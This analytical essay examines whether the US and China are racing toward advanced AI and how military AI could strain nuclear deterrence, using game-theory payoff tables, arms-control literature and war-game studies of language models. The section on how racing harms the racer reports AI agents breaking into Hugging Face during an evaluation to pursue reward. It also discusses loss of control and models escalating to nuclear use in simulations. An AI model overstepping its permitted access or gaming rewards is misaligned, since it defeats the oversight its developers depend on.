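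The usual motive for racing is the hope of a decisive strategic advantage, or the fear that a rival will get one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this reasoning the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, so even a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. That country could use its AI to develop new weapons and disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Supporters also assume that people would stay in control of the AI.

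The United States partly fits the definition. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", proposed removing regulatory barriers. Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Washington also tries to slow China by restricting its access to chips.

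But the administration's idea of winning is largely commercial. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. Katzke and Futerman (2025) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dominance view had so far had little influence on American military and industrial policy. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. Rendall and colleagues see the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently.

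China's official plans give less support to the idea of a race. The government does not mention AGI or superintelligence in its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. It wants to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. In its March 2026 Five-Year Plan, it promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably need to do. It has also kept out most of the approved H200 chips, which a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have let in.

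Xi Jinping treats AI as a matter of national strength. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Such statements fit a policy of self-reliance at least as well as they fit Abiri's reading, that Xi is describing a zero-sum contest for national survival. The passages Abiri quotes do not mention AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This fits an episode from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. According to Transformer, one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In his article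 with Loke, Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals that people did not expect or want, and so endanger humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal did not propose that China build superintelligence, but it did not call for slowing AI development either. Chinese leaders who come to believe in an intelligence explosion might decide that they need an agreement with Washington, or that they need to build superintelligence first.

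Other Chinese experts doubt that American-style AI is worth so much. The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao responded to Washington's new term "super intelligence" by arguing that heavy spending on AI had produced few productivity gains outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding still holds for what the Chinese government has said and done in public. It is less certain for what Chinese leaders think in private, because outsiders have to infer that from speeches and rule changes. China's restraint may come partly from a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, and that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs. If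 the shortage ends, that reason for restraint will weaken.

### Why two reluctant governments might race anyway

Two governments may race even if both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse this with a game in which each government either races or refrains. They begin with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. If both refrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

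If China refrains, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by refraining. Racing is the dominant strategy for the United States because it is better whatever China does, and the same holds for China. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, since both countries race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they refrained.

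Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs to reflect their case against racing. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than refraining and sometimes better. If the rival refrains, a government gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the government gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining, so it should still race if there is any chance that its rival will.

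Refraining can be the better choice only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. That is plausible, since a rushed AGI project could escape its owner's control even if the rival refrains. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and refraining alone 0. If the rival refrains with probability *p*, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, on average, and refraining is worth 3*p*. Refraining is therefore better only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to refrain.

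In their final version, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum keep the payoff for racing alone at 3 but raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation. A country then does better by refraining if its rival is at least a little over 33 percent likely to refrain too.

| Assumption | Both refrain | Both race | Race alone | Refrain alone | When refraining is better |
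|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Never |
| Racing is riskier | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Never |
| Winner may not dominate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Never (equal if the rival is certain to refrain) |
| Racing alone is worth 2 (not in the paper) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | *p* above 1/2 |
| Cooperation brings gains | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | *p* above 1/3 |

These percentages are illustrations rather than estimates, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. The increase to 5 is also open to question, because two governments that decide not to race would still have to negotiate any joint safety research or enforceable treaty.

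The last two rows of the table describe an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that China was not racing would not persuade a self-interested American government to hold back, since racing would still have a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The payoffs would have to change, for example through sanctions severe enough to make racing alone a bad choice. In an assurance game, the proof could be enough, so inspections and accurate knowledge of the other country's plans are much more valuable.

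False alarms also do more harm in an assurance game. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they may start to race, and China may then follow. There is some anecdotal evidence of this effect. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, attended a conference in Shanghai just as the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

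The two governments may disagree about the payoffs. If American officials believe those in the first row and Chinese officials believe those in the last, the Americans will race whatever China does, and the Chinese will then do better by racing too. Convincing one government that racing is a mistake is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside the possibility that a race could end in something worse than a rival's domination, such as human extinction. If racing alone is still the best outcome for the racer, the game becomes chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what. If racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, a government should not race even when it knows that its rival is racing.

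Rendall and colleagues cite *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, when discussing whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on that question, because in a prisoner's dilemma racing alone must be worth more than mutual restraint.

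There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. AI may improve gradually, in which case a country would need to be many steps ahead to dominate. Rivals can also steal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese labs could probably follow closely if American labs reached superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

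The best counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months would become very large. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible in how AI companies use coding agents. A stolen model would also be less useful to a rival that lacked the chips to run and improve it.

### How racing could harm the racer

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is dangerous even for the country most likely to win. It could still lose, because racing could push its rival to try harder. It could provoke a war, for instance by making its rival fear a permanent loss of power. It could also lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win.

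A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety work and less opportunity to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their systems are less capable than the most capable system they know how to make safe. Developers can run tests to see how close they are to that limit, but the tests are of little use if competition keeps them from pausing. Speed also reduces what researchers can learn. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

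Developers are already having trouble controlling their systems. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly violate rules in pursuit of a reward. The incident makes it harder to assume that developers can rush and still stay in control, though it does not show that a future superintelligence would try to take power.

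Supporters of racing reply that faster progress also helps safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and those systems can do some of the research. This is a serious argument about technical problems, but it applies less to laws and international agreements, which take time to negotiate however good the AI is. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research harder.

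In *Promethean Rivalry*, Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute makes a different case for racing. He argues that the competition is under way and unavoidable, that China is unlikely to cooperate much, and that China's poor safety culture is probably the largest source of catastrophic risk. He thinks the United States should extend its lead as far as it can, because near-equality would push both countries to lower their standards. Hatz describes modelling by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that supports part of this argument, finding that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

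But if Chinese companies keep catching up within months, an American sprint could produce the close race that Drexel wants to avoid. And a lead would reduce the danger only if the United States used some of it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would slow down, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

In *Racing Toward Clarity*, an essay in a 2025 RAND collection, Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make the relationship between the two countries more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among scholars who think that AGI might be less prone to the emotions and reasoning errors that distort human decisions. Leaders advised by AGI might misjudge a rival less often and start fewer wars by mistake. If so, faster development would bring those benefits sooner.

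Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could make decisions more rational, but they point to several problems. AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people understand intuitively. It learns partly from human data, so it can pick up human biases, and an adversary may be able to manipulate it. Leaders who did not recognise these limits could rely on it too much in a crisis. Kreps's argument is therefore a stronger reason to want reliable AI advisers than to hurry to build them. Hurrying helps only if the resulting advisers are trustworthy and the race to build them does not itself cause a crisis.

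### Using the race against regulation

American technology companies have used competition with China to oppose regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the planned AI Action Plan. In those comments, OpenAI cited the need to beat China when asking for looser copyright rules.

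Politicians make the same argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May of that year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would lose the AI race without it.

Warnings that regulation would help China win the AI race do not always persuade lawmakers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. California's governor did veto SB 1047, but mainly because it regulated models by their size and not by how people used them. The warnings may also be correct even when they serve a company's interests. Some people who warn about China sincerely believe that it could win, and Anthropic has called for tighter export controls as well as faster deployment of AI.

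Abiri calls the policy behind this rhetoric the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government gives up safety rules in the hope of gaining a technological lead, and promises to deal with the risks once it has won. When several governments do this, they end up in what he calls "mutually assured deregulation", in which all of them take on more risk and none gets a lasting lead. He argues that the policy makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would have slowed developers considerably, and the extra speed helps national security more than the missing rules harm it.

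The evidence that leads do not last is fairly good for released models, since Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with them. It is less clear for the most advanced unreleased systems. Abiri's case that good rules barely slow innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. The effects of car exhaust rules may be a poor guide to the effects of requiring companies to delay a powerful model for several months.

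Whether deregulation improves security depends on what the rules would have prevented. Abiri argues that without safeguards, AI will make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and help small groups build biological weapons later. A country that deregulates to beat China would face those dangers at home, whoever won the race. This is a strong objection to scrapping all safety rules, but not to removing rules that do little to improve safety.

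The Chinese government has also eased its rules to help its companies. It dropped a proposal for blanket licensing from its 2023 regulations on generative AI, which Reuters called "far less onerous" than the draft. Companies must still file details of their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments. Many of these rules do more to protect the Communist Party's control over information than to guard against dangerous AI. They still burden Chinese developers, who have nevertheless stayed close to their American competitors.

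## Could military AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Military AI is unlikely to let the United States or China destroy the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. It could still make a crisis more dangerous, because leaders may fear such an attack even if it would fail, and because AI could give them less time to decide and worse information. China has more to fear, since its nuclear forces are much smaller.

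### The five pathways of 2023

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described five ways military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict or nuclear war between the United States and China.

| Pathway | How it could raise the risk | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Many small improvements together give China an edge | Conventional only |
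| Decision-making and information | Leaders get less time, bad advice or disinformation | Both |
| Uncrewed autonomous systems | Leaders take more risks with machines than with crews, or a machine malfunctions | Mainly conventional |
| Intelligence and surveillance | AI exposes forces that used to be hard to find | Both |
| Command and communications | Leaders fear losing control of their forces, so they act early | Both |

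Jacob Stokes, the lead author, explained these pathways to a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). He said that using AI to track mobile missiles and submarines was "still only theoretical" but might become feasible in the medium term. At the time, none of China's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy.

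*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, surveillance, targeting and related work. The requests show what the military wants, but not whether it ever got a working system. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries have already built AI into many of their weapons and support systems. Qi calls the prospect of disarming a nuclear rival "both a possibility and a temptation", though neither government has publicly shown that it can do this.

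### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Moving trucks can protect nuclear missiles on land much as submarines do at sea. AI could help an attacker find the trucks and submarines by combining data from satellites, radar and undersea sensors. To disarm its opponent, the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon, track each one until its own missiles arrived, and hit them all at about the same time.

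Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
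| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. Even if its missiles never miss, it needs at least a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one.

These figures change a great deal if the attacker's failures are correlated. Cloud cover, a broken satellite link or a good decoy could spoil many attacks at once, while a stolen list of positions could expose every launcher. In the extreme case, a single method has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying all 100 launchers and otherwise destroys none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. The attacker also faces a 5 percent risk of retaliation from all 100.

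Correlation can therefore make a disarming strike much more likely to succeed. A country can protect itself by using several kinds of forces with different weaknesses, since a method for spotting trucks from space won't find submarines. The attacker would also have to know how reliable its method was, and could not find out by trying it.

Chinese experts worried about American detection long before modern AI. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese arms-control specialist, explains that China once relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the size of its small arsenal secret so that no attacker could be sure of destroying all of it. As American detection improved, China turned to mobile missiles and submarines. According to the essay, the United States has since got better at detecting Chinese submarines in the South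 China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to develop ways to watch mobile missiles from space.

### Missile defence

Missile defence makes an incomplete first strike more attractive, because the defence only has to stop the missiles that survive. Suppose each of the 100 launchers carries one single-warhead missile, and American defences stop 80 percent of the missiles China fires. If China fires all 100, about 20 get through. If the United States strikes first with the 95 percent success rate above, each missile has only a 1 percent chance of surviving and then getting through. The chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 percent without defences to about 37 percent with them.

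A 63 percent chance of losing at least one city would still deter almost any leader, but the example shows why Chinese planners could worry about a defence far too weak to stop a full Chinese attack. The Brookings essay says missile defence alarms Chinese security experts more than any other American development. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and has long said they are meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea.

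In May 2025, Trump announced plans for a much larger system called Golden Dome. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese scholar cited in the essay, observed that the United States had never publicly aimed its strategic missile defences at rivals of similar strength. AI might help such a system tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to targets. The system would still need enough working sensors and interceptors, and China could respond with more missiles or better decoys.

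### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could also try to stop leaders from ordering a launch. It would have to break into networks that are partly cut off from the outside, stay hidden, and keep the networks disabled until it had destroyed the nuclear weapons or overthrown the government. AI systems such as Mythos make breaking in easier, but they also help defenders.

A more likely danger is that one side misreads an attack during a conventional war. Stokes describes a Chinese plan to defeat American forces by attacking the links between them, such as satellite communications and supply systems. If American nuclear forces depend on some of the same satellites, officials in Washington might mistake an attack on them for the start of a nuclear strike. China's DF-26 missile creates a similar risk because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces hunting for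 conventional DF-26s could destroy nuclear ones by mistake.

Stokes warns that better command systems, and better attacks on them, could create "use or lose" pressure on both governments. According to the Brookings essay, Chinese experts similarly fear that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems could lead to an inadvertent launch, and the two countries have had constructive talks about this risk.

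### Can countermeasures preserve retaliation?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do so, he writes, AI would have to enable either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence.

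A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. AI might improve simulations of a strike, but without real tests the attacker could not tell whether their predictions were accurate. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible even for quantum computers, and that defenders can use decoys to make the task as hard as they like.

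The threatened country also has many possible countermeasures:

- **Against tracking:** It could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea.
- **Against missile defence:** It could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because of American missile defences.
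- **Against cyberattacks:** It could isolate its command systems more strictly and give the people who send and receive orders random codes on paper.

Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would not give a country enough of a military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival to justify panic. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

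One objection is that countermeasures may come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Submarines of this class are due to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up research enough, a rival could find a weakness in such a submarine long before the navy could replace it. Some countermeasures, including decoys and new codes, are much quicker, but a country has to know about a weakness before it can respond.

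Fearon accepts that countermeasures to restore a country's ability to retaliate could bring new dangers as well as high costs. He suggests that a country facing perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, or program its missiles to need no further orders after launch. Either might preserve the ability to retaliate, but would also make an accident or an unauthorised attack more likely.

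A further objection is that leaders may act on fear of a disarming strike even when such a strike would fail. If Chinese leaders doubted that their missiles would survive, they might move them out of their bases during a crisis, let local commanders launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning. American officials could then mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire.

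Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a disarming strike merely because AI has improved the odds, and that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely danger. The countermeasures argument is therefore a good reply to people who expect AI to bring world domination, but a weaker one to people who fear an accidental war, because it depends on what leaders believe at the time.

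### China's nuclear build-up

China has far more nuclear weapons than it did a few years ago. The Pentagon put its stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. In December 2025 it reported that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, and it still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

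According to the Brookings essay, China's growing arsenal is generally stabilising because it makes retaliation more certain. Many Chinese nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" in the narrow American sense, but another school treats nuclear weapons as only one part of relations between countries. Zhao (2024) writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that China's political leaders have never accepted the narrow definition.

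American experts disagree about whether the United States should accept that China can retaliate. Some call China's ability to do so "a fact of life". Others want to reduce the damage that China could do, partly because they fear that a China confident in its nuclear deterrent would be more willing to fight a conventional war. The Brookings essay argues that American policy is contradictory, because Washington asks for talks about strategic stability while building defences that could weaken China's deterrent.

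AI may have contributed to China's nuclear build-up but probably wasn't the main cause. Stokes lists Chinese worries about AI-assisted tracking and uncrewed weapons as one of several possible reasons. Zhao thinks even missile defence is unlikely to have been the main cause. American defences had improved gradually, and China did not greatly expand its arsenal after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China also built three large fields of missile silos at once, although fixed silos are not the cheapest answer to missile defences. Many Chinese nuclear experts seemed not to have expected this.

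Zhao thinks that Xi wanted a larger arsenal mainly for political reasons, including to make the United States accept a stable relationship with China. According to Sukin and Mukherjee's *The Evolving Global Landscape of Nuclear Security*, the scholar Nicola Leveringhaus gives a more mixed explanation, in which Chinese leaders also felt vulnerable to American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. The two accounts suggest that limiting military AI alone would do little to stop the build-up, though new American defences could speed it up.

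China's new missile silos could make warning time more important. An attacker knows where the silos are, so China has a reason to launch the missiles in them before incoming warheads land. Zhao notes that China has become more interested in this policy, called launch-under-attack.

### Less time to decide

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A government that plans to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land has to detect the attack, check the warning and decide within that time. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

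*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave officials less time to respond. Some strategists therefore favour automated systems that would ensure retaliation if an attack disabled a country's command system. The Soviet Union built one, known as Dead Hand. AI might also make warning systems more accurate, which would give officials more time to think. AI weakens deterrence by shortening decision time only if faster weapons or automated responses take away more time than better warning adds.

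Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the Perry World House collection, warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can step in. This could become a nuclear war only if governments let machines launch nuclear weapons or if automated conventional fighting escalated. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, and Xi and Biden jointly affirmed this in 2024. A flash war is therefore more likely to start with drones or conventional missiles.

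Governments may still be tempted to automate their nuclear forces. In survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), nuclear threats seemed more credible when an automated system backed them, because people then had less control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honor a promise to keep humans in control, especially a weaker power that was losing ground.

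### Advice from machines

A person can control the launch decision and still rely on bad advice from a machine. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. This kind of reliance could cause a war only if the advice reached leaders, was wrong in a dangerous direction, and persuaded them.

Researchers have tested some of this with war games. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then ran the same game with language models. The game had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and reacted strongly to the scenario's framing.

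In Payne's own experiment, three language models played the leaders of invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model predicted what its opponent would do, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The models had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

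Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited battlefield strikes, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model made a concession, and opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

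Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios with different countries and wordings, asking each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat.

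The results differ partly because Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, if the turns were independent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models led countries through long crises that they could win or lose, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single piece of advice.

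Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, and some models cited China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

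The results can also change with language and instructions. The game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same final decision in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. English-only tests may therefore be a poor guide to the advice Chinese officers would get. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple changes to an earlier war game substantially reduced escalation.

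Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared their models with human players, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. Payne ran few games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain some of the deadlines' apparent effect. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which left out options such as asking for more information. None of these experiments tested whether leaders would follow the advice. The experiments give good reasons to distrust a single answer from a language model in a crisis, but they don't measure how much AI advice raises the risk of war.

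### Uncertainty about who is stronger

Wars can start because both sides expect to win. AI could make this more likely because each side's capabilities are hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military systems.

But uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. Fearon points out that a military that suspects hidden intrusions will be less confident in any complicated operation, which could make it less willing to start a war. Uncertainty can cause a war only if at least one side is too optimistic about its chances.

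Much of this uncertainty concerns conventional war, as does much of AI's effect on the military balance. Better maintenance, training and logistics, and drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, could help China fight over Taiwan without affecting America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI could also help China target American bases in the western Pacific, which its missiles already threaten. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory.

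A conventional advantage would still not guarantee victory in a war between nuclear powers. Fearon compares such a war to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A country losing the conventional battle can keep accepting more risk, so the outcome may depend on which side cares more about Taiwan.

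## Would either side attack to stop the other pulling ahead in AI?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to start a war just to stop the other's AI programme. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither can be sure that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it would be less risky for the attacker, though the victim could retaliate with a more damaging attack. The danger would grow if one government became convinced that the other was about to gain an unbeatable lead.

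### Why promises may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that a rising state can promise not to use its future strength against a rival, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem severe.

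Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, such as influence over a region. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to the declining state. If it waits, its chance of winning will certainly fall to 30 percent. The rising state could then expect 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 from a war, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less. The declining state could get at most 0.35 by bargaining later, so it does better by attacking now.

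More generally, let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning today, and *q* the chance that its position will worsen. Let Δ be the share it would then lose, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the costs of war to the declining and the rising state. Fighting now is worth *p* − *c*₁. The best later bargain is worth *p* − *q*Δ + *c*₂ on average, because the rising state would give up as much as *c*₂ to avoid a war. Fighting now beats even that bargain when

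*q*Δ > *c*₁ + *c*₂.

| Possible fall (Δ) | Chance of the fall (*q*) | Expected fall (*q*Δ) | Total war costs | Does fighting beat the best later bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 | 1 | No |

Nuclear weapons change the result by raising the expected damage from war. If a war has a 10 percent chance of going nuclear, and a nuclear war would do the two sides damage worth ten times what they are fighting over, that risk alone makes the expected damage equal to the whole stake. A side that falls behind can't lose more than that, so falling behind, however far, would not justify a war.

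When the expected fall is smaller than the costs of war, peace is possible but not guaranteed. In the example with a 10 percent risk, the declining state would get only 0.52 on average if the rising state always drove the hardest bargain it could. That is slightly less than the 0.55 it could get by fighting, but a concession worth 0.03 today would close the gap, and Fearon's full model allows for such concessions. War occurs when the rising state could not make up for the coming loss even by conceding everything it could today.

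People who disagree about whether AI could cause a preventive war often disagree about how much power the side that falls behind would lose. Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection implies a small loss, while supporters of the dominance doctrine expect a nearly total one. If those supporters are right, leaders could have reason to attack even if they thought the loss unlikely. The third row of the table shows that a one-in-four chance of losing nearly everything can be enough if a war would do little damage to the side that starts it.

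### What the formula leaves out

An attack can fail. If it has only a 30 percent chance of stopping the rival's rise, and so preventing an otherwise certain fall of 0.3, its expected benefit is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by going to war. An attack that only delays the rival is worth even less, unless the attacker can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

The formula also treats war as the only kind of attack. Suppose covert sabotage has an expected loss of 0.01. A 10 percent chance of losing 0.3 would then justify sabotage that worked more than a third of the time. A government with good reason to avoid war could therefore still have good reason to try sabotage.

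A government that fears for its survival may not think in terms of shares. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would end Communist Party rule, and that China could survive a nuclear war, they might prefer war. Most leaders would probably doubt both beliefs, but the formula cannot rule this out, because it assumes that nuclear war is worse than any loss to a rival.

The formula also omits the fear that humans will lose control of AI as a motive for attack. In Fearon's account, the declining state would not need to fight if it could trust the rising state's promises. But a government that expects its rival's AI to escape human control has a reason to attack even if it trusts the rival completely.

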